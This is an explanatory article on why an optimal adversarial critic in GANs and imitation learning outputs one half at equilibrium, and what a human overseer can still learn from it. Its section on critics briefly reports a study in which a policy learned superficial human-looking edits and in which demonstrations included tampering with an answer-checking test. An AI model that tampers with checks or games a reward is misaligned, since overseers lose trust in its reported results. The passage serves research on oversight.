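# Why an optimal adversarial critic carries no information at equilibrium

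## The contest between a generator and its critic

Adversarial training builds an AI model by setting it against a second model. The first model, the generator, produces outputs such as images, computer programs or stories. The second, the critic, is rewarded for finding flaws in these outputs or for telling them apart from reference items, such as photographs or text that people wrote. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known example, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. The critic in a GAN is called the discriminator, and it outputs the probability that an item is real data rather than the generator's work. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve until the fakes pass for genuine.

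A human overseer outside the contest who has to decide whether to trust the generator could consult the critic, which was trained to catch this particular generator. But as the generator improves, the critic's verdict on any one item becomes less informative. According to Google's *GAN Training*, a page from a course for developers, the discriminator's accuracy drops toward 50 percent, no better than a coin flip, and its feedback "gets less meaningful over time". In the ideal case that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, the discriminator outputs one half for every item. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) notes the same problem in language models, where a critic that labels an answer as an expert's or a model's is reduced to random guessing against an optimal model.

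### One round of training

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called the noise, into an image (or another kind of data). Different noise gives a different image, so the generator defines a probability distribution over images. The procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues is as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of real images from the data and an equal number of noise lists, which the generator turns into images.
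2. The discriminator receives both batches and outputs a probability D(x) for each image x. The program knows which images are real. It credits the discriminator with log D(x) for a real image and log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one, then shifts the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average credit.
3. The program draws fresh noise, and the discriminator, now frozen, rates the resulting images. This time the program shifts the generator's parameters, in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(x)). That means toward images that the discriminator rates as more probably real.
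4. The cycle starts again.

If a discriminator assigns a real photograph a 0.9 probability of being real and a generated image a 0.2 probability, its score (in natural logarithms) is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. A perfect discriminator would score 0. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.6, the discriminator's score falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02.

Each model stays fixed while the other learns because otherwise, according to Google, the generator would be training against a discriminator that keeps changing. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator updates for each generator update, but used one in their experiments because it required the least computation. Training the discriminator to perfection in every round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would overfit. In practice, they also trained the generator to maximize log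 D(x) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(x)). Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D(x)) is then almost flat, so the generator learns little from it. Maximizing log D(x) gives the generator a much stronger gradient and leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

Pfau and Vinyals (2016) stress in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that only the discriminator has direct access to real samples, while the generator learns from the error signal passed back through the discriminator. The generator therefore gets no signal to correct a difference between real and generated images that the discriminator has not detected.

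When the generator produces text, the error signal cannot flow back into it, because sampling words is a discrete step. The generator is instead trained by reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward for each finished output and is usually called a "policy". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a policy to repair faulty programs. Given a problem statement and a faulty program, the policy writes some reasoning and a corrected program. Unit tests check the correction. The discriminator, also a language model, sees the problem, the faulty program and the correction, but not the reasoning, and outputs the probability that a human wrote the correction. The policy's reward is the test result (1 or 0) multiplied by that probability. A correction that passes every test and scores 0.7 with the discriminator therefore earns 0.7, while one that fails any test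 earns 0.

### What the critic looks for

Like the discriminators described so far, the critic of Cai and colleagues judges where an item came from, but its final version compares an expert's answer with the policy's side by side and may declare a tie. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning, describes a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, whose "critic" outputs a score rather than a probability. The score can be any number, and the only limit is on how steeply it may change between nearby items.

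A critic trained to judge where an output came from does not measure how good it is, so an overseer who treats its score as a measure of quality will go wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained their program-repair policy on the discriminator's score alone, the policy learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its corrections became no more accurate. In another of their experiments, on arithmetic puzzles, a tenth of the demonstrations included tampering with the test meant to check the answer. A policy that matched those demonstrations perfectly would tamper just as often, and a critic that judges only origin would have no basis for scoring it lower.

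Other critics earn their reward by naming a flaw. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic reads a generated text or program and proposes one specific way it probably fails, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that the program mishandles. A validator, meaning an outside check such as running the test, then determines whether the flaw is real. The critic gets 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the generator gets the opposite. The overseer receives a claim that anyone with access to the validator can check, rather than a probability.

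The term "critic" has an older use in reinforcement learning, in "actor-critic" methods. There, the critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and it is trained to be accurate, so it gains nothing when the actor does badly. Pfau and Vinyals describe the two models' objectives as typically complementary, but they also show that a GAN is an unusual special case of actor-critic methods. In this case, the environment randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one and gives a reward of 1 whenever the image is real, so the actor cannot affect the reward. The critic learns which features predict reward, and the actor moves toward those features. The critic then has to lower its estimates for them because the rewards did not rise. The conflict between the models comes from this unusual environment. In an ordinary one, a critic that estimates value would give an excellent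 actor a high value.

### The contest as a game

In game theory, a game is **zero-sum** when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1. The original GAN contest is zero-sum because the generator tries to lower the same quantity that the discriminator tries to raise. The rewards in *RLAC* add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing what either player should do.

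A **pure strategy** fixes the player's action in advance. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) uses an example from *The Simpsons*, in which Bart always plays rock. A **best response** is a strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy. Lisa plays paper, her best response to Bart, and wins. A **mixed strategy** chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as when a player rolls a die to pick rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each.

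An **equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser could win by showing the other face. If both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their pure strategies.

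Nachbar works through an opponent who falls short of the even mix, playing rock a sixth of the time, paper a third and scissors half. Against this opponent rock earns an average of 1/6 per game and paper loses 1/3, so it pays to know the difference. Against the even mix every reply earns exactly 0 and knowledge of the opponent is worth nothing. Something similar holds in a GAN. The generator's strategy is the distribution of its outputs, and the discriminator's strategy is the rule that assigns a probability to each item. Any respect in which generated images differ from real ones is a lean that the discriminator can exploit, and once no lean is left, no rule does better than chance. (A discriminator that outputs one half for every item is still playing a pure strategy, because its rule is fixed. A critic that has to answer "real" or "generated" and in effect tosses a coin is playing a mixed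 one.)

Training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. *The Minimax Principle II* gives a toy game in which one player picks a number x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The only equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players adjust their numbers in small steps, each to improve its own result, they circle that point or spiral away from it.

### What it means for a verdict to carry information

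If a kitchen has a fire during 1 hour in every 100, a person in the next room should put the probability of a fire at 1 percent before listening for the smoke alarm. This is the **prior**, the probability before taking the evidence into account. The **posterior** is the probability afterward. If the alarm sounds in 95 percent of the hours with a fire and 1 percent of the hours without one, then over 10,000 hours it will sound in 95 hours with a fire and 99 hours without. The posterior once it sounds is therefore 95 out of 194, or 49 percent.

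Over the same 10,000 hours, an alarm that sounds at random in a tenth of all hours would sound during 10 of the 100 hours with a fire and 990 of the 9,900 without. The probability of a fire given that this alarm sounds is 10 out of 1,000, the same 1 percent the person started with. Doctors summarise a positive test result by its likelihood ratio, the probability of that result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test with a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value. The random alarm has a ratio of 1, compared with 95 for the working alarm.

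**Mutual information** turns this into a single number: how much seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For a fact X and a signal V,

I(X; V) = Σ p(x, v) log₂ ( p(x, v) / (p(x) p(v)) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. When the signal is independent of the fact, p(x, v) equals p(x) p(v), every logarithm is log 1, and the total is zero. In the kitchen there are about 0.081 bits of uncertainty to begin with. The working alarm removes 0.055 of them and the random alarm none. An alarm that never sounds also removes none, so noise and silence are equally useless.

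In a GAN, X is whether an item is real or generated, and V is the discriminator's verdict. The prior is the base rate, meaning the share of real items among those the discriminator receives, which is usually one half in training. But mutual information is between two particular quantities, so a signal that carries no information about one quantity can still carry a good deal about another.

### Where an overseer can look

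The verdict on a single item is evidence about that item, and it is the evidence that disappears as the generator wins.

If the critic can't tell generated items from real ones when training ends, its failure is evidence about the generator as a whole. *The Minimax Principle II* makes this precise. Suppose a discriminator labels every item "real" or "fake". Its advantage is the rate at which it labels real items "real" minus the rate at which it labels generated items "real". A discriminator with rates of 80 percent and 30 percent has an advantage of 0.5. The largest advantage any discriminator could achieve equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. If even the best possible discriminator has an advantage of zero, the generator's outputs follow the same distribution as the real data, so the overseer has learned something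 substantial about the generator even though the critic's individual verdicts carry no information. However, this result concerns the best possible discriminator, and a trained network may fail because it is weaker than that.

The overseer can also test the critic on items whose origin or flaws the overseer already knows, much as one tests a silent smoke alarm by holding something smoking under it. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* quotes such a test from the paper on BigGAN, an image generator. BigGAN's developers ran the discriminators on real photographs used in training and on real photographs kept out of it, to see whether the discriminators had learned a general boundary between real and generated images or had memorised the training set. Because every photograph was real, the developers knew the right answers and could use the verdicts to measure the discriminators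 themselves.

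## Why the ideal discriminator answers one half

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the value of one half for an idealised contest. They assumed that the discriminator can be any function from items to probabilities, and that both players work with the true distributions rather than samples from them. They first found the discriminator's best response to a fixed generator, then asked which generator does best against a discriminator that always responds that way.

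### The best response to a fixed generator

Let p_data(x) be the probability that a draw from the real data is item x, and p_g(x) the probability that the generator produces x. (For images with continuous pixel values these are probability densities, and the sums below become integrals.) The discriminator earns log D(x) for a real item and log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one, so its average score is

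V(G, D) = Σ p_data(x) log D(x) + Σ p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Since the discriminator can be any function, its output for one item does not restrict its output for another, and the maximum can be found one item at a time. Take a single item and write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for the discriminator's output. The item contributes

a log y + b log(1 − y).

Raising y increases the first term at the rate a/y and lowers the second at the rate b/(1 − y). The contribution peaks where the two rates are equal, which means a(1 − y) = by, or y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator, written D\*, is therefore

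D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, interprets D\*(x) as a posterior probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next item comes from the data or from the generator. Then D\*(x) is the probability that the coin chose the data, given that the item is x. Dividing D\*(x) by 1 − D\*(x) gives p_data(x)/p_g(x), a likelihood ratio like those doctors use to summarise test results. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2016) describes estimating this ratio as the key approximation that sets GANs apart from other generative models.

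An example with only two possible images, a circle and a square, illustrates the formula. In the real data, 80 percent of images are circles, while an untrained generator produces circles and squares equally often. Out of 100 real and 100 generated images, 130 are circles, of which 80 are real, and 70 are squares, of which 20 are real. The optimal discriminator outputs 80/130, or 0.615, for a circle and 20/70, or 0.286, for a square.

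The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates highly, so it shifts toward circles. When 70 percent of its images are circles, the discriminator's answer is 80/150 (0.533) for a circle and 20/50 (0.4) for a square. At 80 percent, the answers are 80/160 and 20/40, both exactly one half. If the generator overshoots and produces only circles, the answer is 80/180 (0.444) for a circle and 1 for a square, because every square is now real. Training then pushes the generator back toward squares.

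### What the generator minimises

Against an optimal discriminator, the generator faces the score that results from putting D\* into V:

Σ p_data(x) log [ p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) ] + Σ p_g(x) log [ p_g(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) ].

Let m(x) be the average of the two probabilities, so that p_data(x) + p_g(x) = 2m(x). Each logarithm then splits into −log 2 and the logarithm of a ratio to m. Because the probabilities in each sum add up to 1, the two −log 2 terms come to −log 4, and what remains is

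Σ p_data(x) log [ p_data(x)/m(x) ] + Σ p_g(x) log [ p_g(x)/m(x) ].

Each of these sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Half the total of the two is the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, or JSD, between the data and the generator's output. The optimal discriminator's score is therefore

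max V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g).

A discriminator that outputs one half for every sample scores log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.386 in natural logarithms. Anything the optimal discriminator scores above this constant comes from differences between the two distributions. In the example, it scores −1.285 against the untrained generator, which is 0.101 above the constant. The generator can lower this score only by reducing the divergence, which reaches zero only when p_g equals p_data. Then D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (2 p_data(x)) = ½.

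The divergence is also a measure of information. Hoyos Osorio, Skean and colleagues (2021), in *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence*, recall a well-known result that the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between an item and its origin when a fair coin picks the origin. The definition of mutual information confirms it. The probability that an item is real and equal to x is ½ p_data(x). The probability that an item is real is ½, and the probability that an item from either source is x is m(x). The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore p_data(x)/m(x), and for generated items it is p_g(x)/m(x). Weighting each logarithm by its probability gives

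I(origin; item) = ½ Σ p_data(x) log [ p_data(x)/m(x) ] + ½ Σ p_g(x) log [ p_g(x)/m(x) ],

which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. "No information" is thus an exact description of the ideal equilibrium. The generator's objective, once the discriminator is optimal, is to reduce the number of bits that an item reveals about where it came from, and at equilibrium that number is zero.

For the untrained generator in the example, the information is half of 0.101, which is 0.051 in natural logarithms, or 0.073 bits. An image's origin has one bit of uncertainty before we see the image, so seeing a single image removes about 7 percent of it. If the generator never produced an image that occurs in the data, every image would reveal its origin and provide the full bit.

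The discriminator computes its verdict from the item alone, so the verdict cannot carry more information about the item's origin than the item does. D\* preserves all of that information. In the example, its verdicts for a circle and a square differ whenever the two shapes have different odds of being real. Once the distributions coincide, the item contains no information about its origin, so neither a better critic nor a human expert could do better from the same image. The image still contains other information, such as whether it shows a circle, but a verdict of one half for every image carries none of it. The scores of some other critics still reflect how common each kind of item is.

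### The best possible accuracy

An overseer may prefer to think in terms of how often a critic guesses right. When both sources supply equal shares, the most accurate strategy is to name whichever source is more likely to produce the item. It is right with probability

½ Σ max( p_data(x), p_g(x) ).

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The averages add up to 1, and half the gaps add up to the total variation distance (TV), so

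best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(p_data, p_g).

In the example, the untrained generator produces 30 percentage points too few circles and 30 too many squares. The total variation distance is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3, and the discriminator's best accuracy is 65 percent.

| Generator's circles and squares | D\* for a circle | D\* for a square | Best accuracy | Information per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
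| 50% and 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 65% | 0.073 bits |
| 70% and 30% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 55% | 0.010 bits |
| 80% and 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 0.444 | 1.000 | 60% | 0.108 bits |

Lower accuracy does not always mean less information. The discriminator is 60 percent accurate against the generator that produces only circles and 65 percent accurate against the untrained one. Yet images carry more information about their origin, on average, in the circles-only case, because a square must be real. Both measures reach their minimum, 50 percent accuracy and zero information, only when the real and generated distributions are identical.

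An overseer with a large batch of images from one unknown source could still use the small amount of information in the second row. Among 1,000 images, about 800 would be circles if the source were the data and about 700 if it were the generator, with typical chance variation of 13 or 14, so the overseer could identify the source almost without error. In the third row, no batch of independent images is large enough to identify the source, because both sources produce every possible batch with the same probability.

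Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the accuracy formula to audit synthetic data in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*. They train a classifier to separate real from synthetic items and use its error rate to estimate the distance between the distributions. No classifier can beat the optimal one, so any classifier gives only a lower bound: the distance is at least twice its accuracy, minus one. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same inequality for GANs. An accuracy of 60 percent gives a bound of 0.2, while 50 percent gives a bound of zero, which holds for any two distributions. In the example, a classifier that labels every image "real" would be right half the time even against the untrained generator.

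### Why the constant is one half

The value of one half comes from the mix of items in training. Goodfellow states in his tutorial that the discriminator's output is the probability that an item is real on the assumption that half of its inputs are real. If the share of real items is r instead, the same maximisation gives

D\*(x) = r p_data(x) / ( r p_data(x) + (1 − r) p_g(x) ).

When the two distributions are identical, their densities cancel, leaving r, the base rate of real items. If 90 percent of the items are real, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.9 for every item.

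A discriminator that always answers 0.9 is perfectly **calibrated** if 90% of the items are real. Calibration means that, among the items given a certain probability of being real, that proportion are real. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use such a system to argue that calibration is a poor measure of a classifier's worth. They point out that a system that always outputs the base rate has no calibration error but provides no information about individual items, while a somewhat miscalibrated system can be much more useful.

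The missing quality is sharpness, also called resolution, which measures how far the predictions separate items with different true labels. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) decomposes a predictor's mean squared error into the variance of the labels, minus the predictor's sharpness, plus its lack of calibration. With labels of 1 for real and 0 for generated, and equal shares of each, the variance is 0.25. Against the untrained generator in the example, the optimal discriminator has a sharpness of about 0.025 and an error of 0.225. At equilibrium its sharpness is zero and its error is 0.25, although its calibration is perfect in both cases.

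*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to people judging whether images show blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. Because half of the images did, a person who always answered 50 percent would have perfect calibration but zero resolution. A person who was completely confident and wrong every time would have the maximum resolution of 0.25, because reversing the answers would recover every label. By this measure, an overseer who knew how a critic erred could learn far more from one that was always wrong than from one that always output one half.

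The base rate also affects how an overseer should read accuracy. When 90 percent of items are real, a discriminator can be right 90 percent of the time by calling everything real, and it may have no better strategy even when the generator is poor. With the untrained generator and 90 percent real images, a circle is real with probability 0.935 and a square with probability 0.783. The most accurate guess for both is "real", so looking at the image does not improve accuracy. But the probabilities still differ, and an overseer who cared more about missing a fake than about a false alarm could use them to decide which images to inspect.

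After training, the overseer may be looking only at items from the generator. Each item then has zero chance of being real, even though the discriminator outputs one half. That output means only that the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the random smoke alarm.

### What equilibrium guarantees in the ideal case

A constant answer of one half does not by itself show that the discriminator and generator are at equilibrium. A discriminator that has learned nothing could give the same answer, and every generator would then score −log 4 against it, including the untrained one in the example. That discriminator and the untrained generator are not at equilibrium, because the discriminator would raise its score by 0.101 if it answered 0.615 for circles and 0.286 for squares.

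In the ideal game, the absence of any such improvement does guarantee that the generator has matched the data. To see why, take any equilibrium and suppose the generator switched to copying the data exactly, while the discriminator stayed as it was. The score would become

Σ p_data(x) log [ D(x)(1 − D(x)) ].

If the generator switched to the data distribution, the score would be at most −log 4, because the product of a probability and its complement is never more than one quarter. At an equilibrium the generator cannot lower the score by switching, so the score must already be −log 4 or lower. The discriminator cannot raise the score by switching, so the score must also be the maximum for that generator, which is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions. Both conditions hold only if the divergence is zero and the two distributions are identical.

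*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) extends the guarantee to generator–discriminator pairs that are not at equilibrium. It uses the duality gap, which in a zero-sum game is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. For networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's, so a small gap means the two distributions are close.

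The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The discriminator can be any function. If it comes from a limited critic class, the fact that it cannot improve shows only that no critic in that class can do better, which may leave differences between the distributions undetected.
- The players' scores are averages over the exact distributions. In practice nobody knows the densities, as *The Minimax Principle II* notes, so nobody can calculate D\* from the formula, and training has to approximate it from a finite number of samples.
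- Both players have reached their optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution then improves in sufficiently small steps. The proof relies on changing the distribution directly. Real training changes the parameters of a network, and Goodfellow says in his tutorial that the convergence results do not apply there.
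- The generator is able to reproduce the data. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, call this a very special case, because the data in real applications are usually too complex for any generator in the chosen family to match. If the generator in the example could never make more than 70 percent of its images circles, the contest would settle there. The ideal discriminator would keep answering 0.533 and 0.4, and its verdicts would keep their 0.01 bits.

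Even when all of these hold, the formula determines the discriminator's answer only for items that the data or the generator can produce. Neither source in the example produces triangles, so the discriminator's answer for a triangle doesn't affect its score and could be anything. An overseer who showed it a triangle and got 0.99 would learn nothing about whether triangles belong in the data.

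## Why a score that trains its opponent becomes flat

The formula for the optimal discriminator yields one half at equilibrium, but critics whose scores are not probabilities also end up flat. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to the generator being trained only on the critic's scores. Suppose the generator has matched the data, with 80 percent circles and 20 percent squares, and the critic still rates circles above squares. Training then pushes the generator to make more circles, so it no longer matches the data. It can keep matching the data only if the critic gives everything it produces the same score.

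The same rule applies to mixed strategies. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random is at equilibrium only if all three have the same average payoff, because otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worst one. The generator's distribution is a mix of images, and it is also stable only when no image in the mix scores higher than another.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, point out that every generator does equally well against a flat discriminator, so the scores alone do not keep the generator at equilibrium. If the generator drifts, the discriminator's reaction brings it back, as it did when the generator in the example overshot and made only circles. They proved that, under fairly strong conditions, an original GAN that starts close enough to equilibrium converges to it, whereas a Wasserstein GAN can orbit it forever.

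### A constant score in energy-based GANs

*Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun, 2016) replaced the critic's probability with a non-negative number called the energy, D(x). The critic learns to give real items low energy and generated items high energy, up to a fixed margin m. Its loss for a real item is D(x). Its loss for a generated item is m − D(x), or zero if the energy exceeds m. The generator tries to lower the energy of what it produces. In most of the paper's experiments, the critic was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and the energy was the error in the rebuilt image.

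They proved that at any equilibrium the generator matches the data and the energy is a single constant, somewhere between 0 and m, for essentially every item in the data. The critic's own loss does not force this. Take a margin of 10, a generator that has matched the data, and energies of 2 for a circle and 7 for a square. The critic's loss is 0.8 × (2 + 8) + 0.2 × (7 + 3) = 10. Energies of 5 and 5 also give 10, as does any other pair between 0 and 10. But the generator's average energy is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3, and it could cut this to 2 by making only circles, so the pair is not an equilibrium. As Dai and colleagues show, the critic's best response at this point is completely undetermined, and only the generator's side of the contest makes the energies equal. (In the original GAN the discriminator's reward also singles out one half.)

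Zhao and colleagues considered the flat surface a drawback for anyone using the critic afterwards. In one experiment, their critic also classified handwritten digits. They lowered the margin from 16 to 0 over the first 60,000 training steps, so that the critic penalised generated digits less as they became more realistic. After that, they trained the classifier without the generator. With 100 labelled digits, it misclassified 1.04 percent of test images, compared with 1.36 percent for the same classifier trained without a GAN.

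### The critic's scores as prices

Dai and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. Let c(x) be the cost that the critic assigns to item x, with low costs for items that look real. The critic raises, and the generator lowers, the quantity

Σ c(x) [ p_gen(x) − p_data(x) ] + K(p_gen),

where p_gen is the generator's distribution and K is a convex function of it that the designer chooses. This expression is the Lagrangian of a constrained problem: make K as small as possible, subject to p_gen(x) = p_data(x) for every x. The costs are the multipliers on those constraints.

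A multiplier acts as a penalty for breaking a constraint, set just high enough to remove any gain from breaking it. Here c(x) is the penalty for producing more of item x than the data contain. If K is constant, the generator gains nothing by departing from the data, so no item needs a higher penalty than another. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had already found this duality in systems that learn from an expert's behaviour, but they analysed what the generator learns, not the critic.

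The solution for the critic is

c\*(x) = −K′(x) − λ + μ(x).

K′(x) is the rate at which K rises with p_gen(x), measured where the generator matches the data. λ is an arbitrary number that is the same for every item. The last term, μ(x), is zero for items that occur in the data and can be any non-negative number for all others.

### Items that neither source produces

As in the original GAN, the critic's reward does not determine the cost of a triangle, because neither source produces one. At an exact equilibrium, though, a triangle's cost cannot be lower than that of a circle or a square, because otherwise the generator would switch to triangles. The equivalent rule in the original GAN is that a triangle cannot score above one half. But nothing requires a triangle to score worse than a real image. And since the generator gets feedback only on images it produces, training may never reveal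 that triangles score well, in which case even the one-sided limit fails.

A GAN's discriminator is a poor basis for anomaly detection, the task of flagging items unlike the normal data. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes a warning from the original GAN's author that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things". The discriminator compares the data only with the generator's output, so it should catch only anomalies that resemble that output. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) adds that the discriminator gets worse at the task late in training, as its output approaches one half.

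*WAIC, but Why?* (2018) found that several separately trained GANs detect unfamiliar inputs far better than one when the detector measures how much their discriminators disagree. The undetermined term may explain this, because training does not determine the score of an unfamiliar item and each run arrives at a different one.

Single discriminators have nevertheless had some success at this task. In *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, Han, Chen and Liu (2020) attribute this to the differences between real training and the ideal contest. A generator that spreads its output smoothly cannot match a finite list of training images, so even an optimal critic scores the training images above images far from them. Imperfect generators also produce oddities, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, which give the critic practice on something like an anomaly. Many of the detectors they studied use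 the critic's internal features as well as its score. Results varied widely. On handwritten digits, f-AnoGAN averaged 0.799 and EGBAD averaged 0.496, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1.

### A second force on the generator

To keep the critic informative by design, Dai and colleagues gave the generator a second training signal through K. One choice for K is the negative of the generator's entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible items. The generator then gains by varying its output, and the critic has to charge more for rare items to stop it from making too many of them. The optimal cost for items in the data becomes

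c\*(x) = −log p_data(x) + constant.

With the constant set to zero, the penalty is −log 0.8 = 0.223 for a circle and −log 0.2 = 1.609 for a square. The table shows the generator's penalty for different shares of circles. The generator minimises the total in the last column.

| Share of circles | Average cost | Negative entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.916 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| 80% | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.000 |
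| 90% | 0.362 | −0.325 | 0.037 |
| 100% | 0.223 | 0.000 | 0.223 |

The critic's costs push the generator toward circles, and the entropy term pushes it toward an even mix. The two cancel at exactly 80 percent circles, so the generator can stay there even though the costs are unequal. The costs are fixed only up to an arbitrary constant, so an overseer can use only the difference between them. That difference is 1.386, or log 4, because circles are four times as common as squares. Other choices of K give different costs for the same proportions. If K is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the costs are −0.8 for circles and −0.2 for squares, again up to a constant.

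These scores describe how common an item is in the data. A generated circle gets the same score as a real one, so the score still doesn't show whether an item is real or generated. The scores don't measure quality either, since common items aren't always better than rare ones.

Dai and colleagues show that adding K to the original GAN does not achieve the same result. K does not involve the discriminator, so the optimal discriminator still depends only on the ratio of the two densities and outputs one half wherever they are equal. Its outputs can differ between items, and so carry information, only if the generator has not matched the data. In the example, adding the negative entropy to the original GAN's objective would make the game settle at about 61 percent circles, with the discriminator outputting 0.57 for a circle and 0.34 for a square. In the cost-based game, by contrast, every cost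 function gives the critic the same value once the distributions match, so K can determine the costs.

Nobody can calculate the entropy of a neural network's output directly, so Dai and colleagues tried two approximations on points in a plane. They compared these with an original GAN and with their own method without the entropy term. All four generators reproduced the data well. The two critics trained without an entropy term were flat across the data, while the two trained with one reflected the density to differing degrees. When 90 percent of the points came from one cluster and 10 percent from another, the critic trained with the approximation based on distances between neighbouring points ranked the clusters correctly, but the one trained with a bound on the entropy ranked the rarer cluster as denser.

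They also had the critics rank 1,000 images of the handwritten digit 1, half of them real. The critic trained with the neighbour-based entropy term put digits close to the average shape at the top and heavily slanted or unusually thick ones at the bottom. The other critics' rankings showed no such clear pattern.

### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert, such as a simulated robot that already walks well. In Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, the discriminator receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. The policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that pass as the expert's. If it succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every situation and action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that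 this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. An overseer cannot use it to find out what the expert was trying to achieve, or to train a different robot for the same task.

The value of 0.5 is generally exact only when the objective has no entropy term. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives GAIL's objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert minus λ times the policy's entropy, so GAIL is an original GAN with an entropy term added. As in the 61 percent example, a positive λ generally leaves the policy somewhat more random than the expert and the discriminator somewhat off 0.5.

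Fu and colleagues developed an alternative called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which builds the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and f is the part that the discriminator learns. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. Once the policy does the same, D is one half for both actions, so exp f must be 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. That makes f −0.223 for left and −1.609 for right, which are the costs from the entropy example with the sign reversed. An overseer can therefore still tell from f which turn the expert favours and by how much, but not from D, which is the same for both turns.

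The flatness argument still applies to the policy's total reward, log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π, which is zero for both turns at the junction. The −log π term serves as the entropy term by rewarding unlikely actions, so f does not have to be flat.

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, argue that AIRL is hardly adversarial, because its discriminator changes whenever the policy does, whereas a GAN holds its discriminator fixed while the generator updates. They also show that the original justification for AIRL holds only after training has converged on a perfect match, and they give another derivation that does not require such convergence. The separate part f does little harm to imitation. Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL when the task stayed the same. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank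 (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared the two on four simulated robots and found that neither was consistently better.

### Whether the recovered reward transfers

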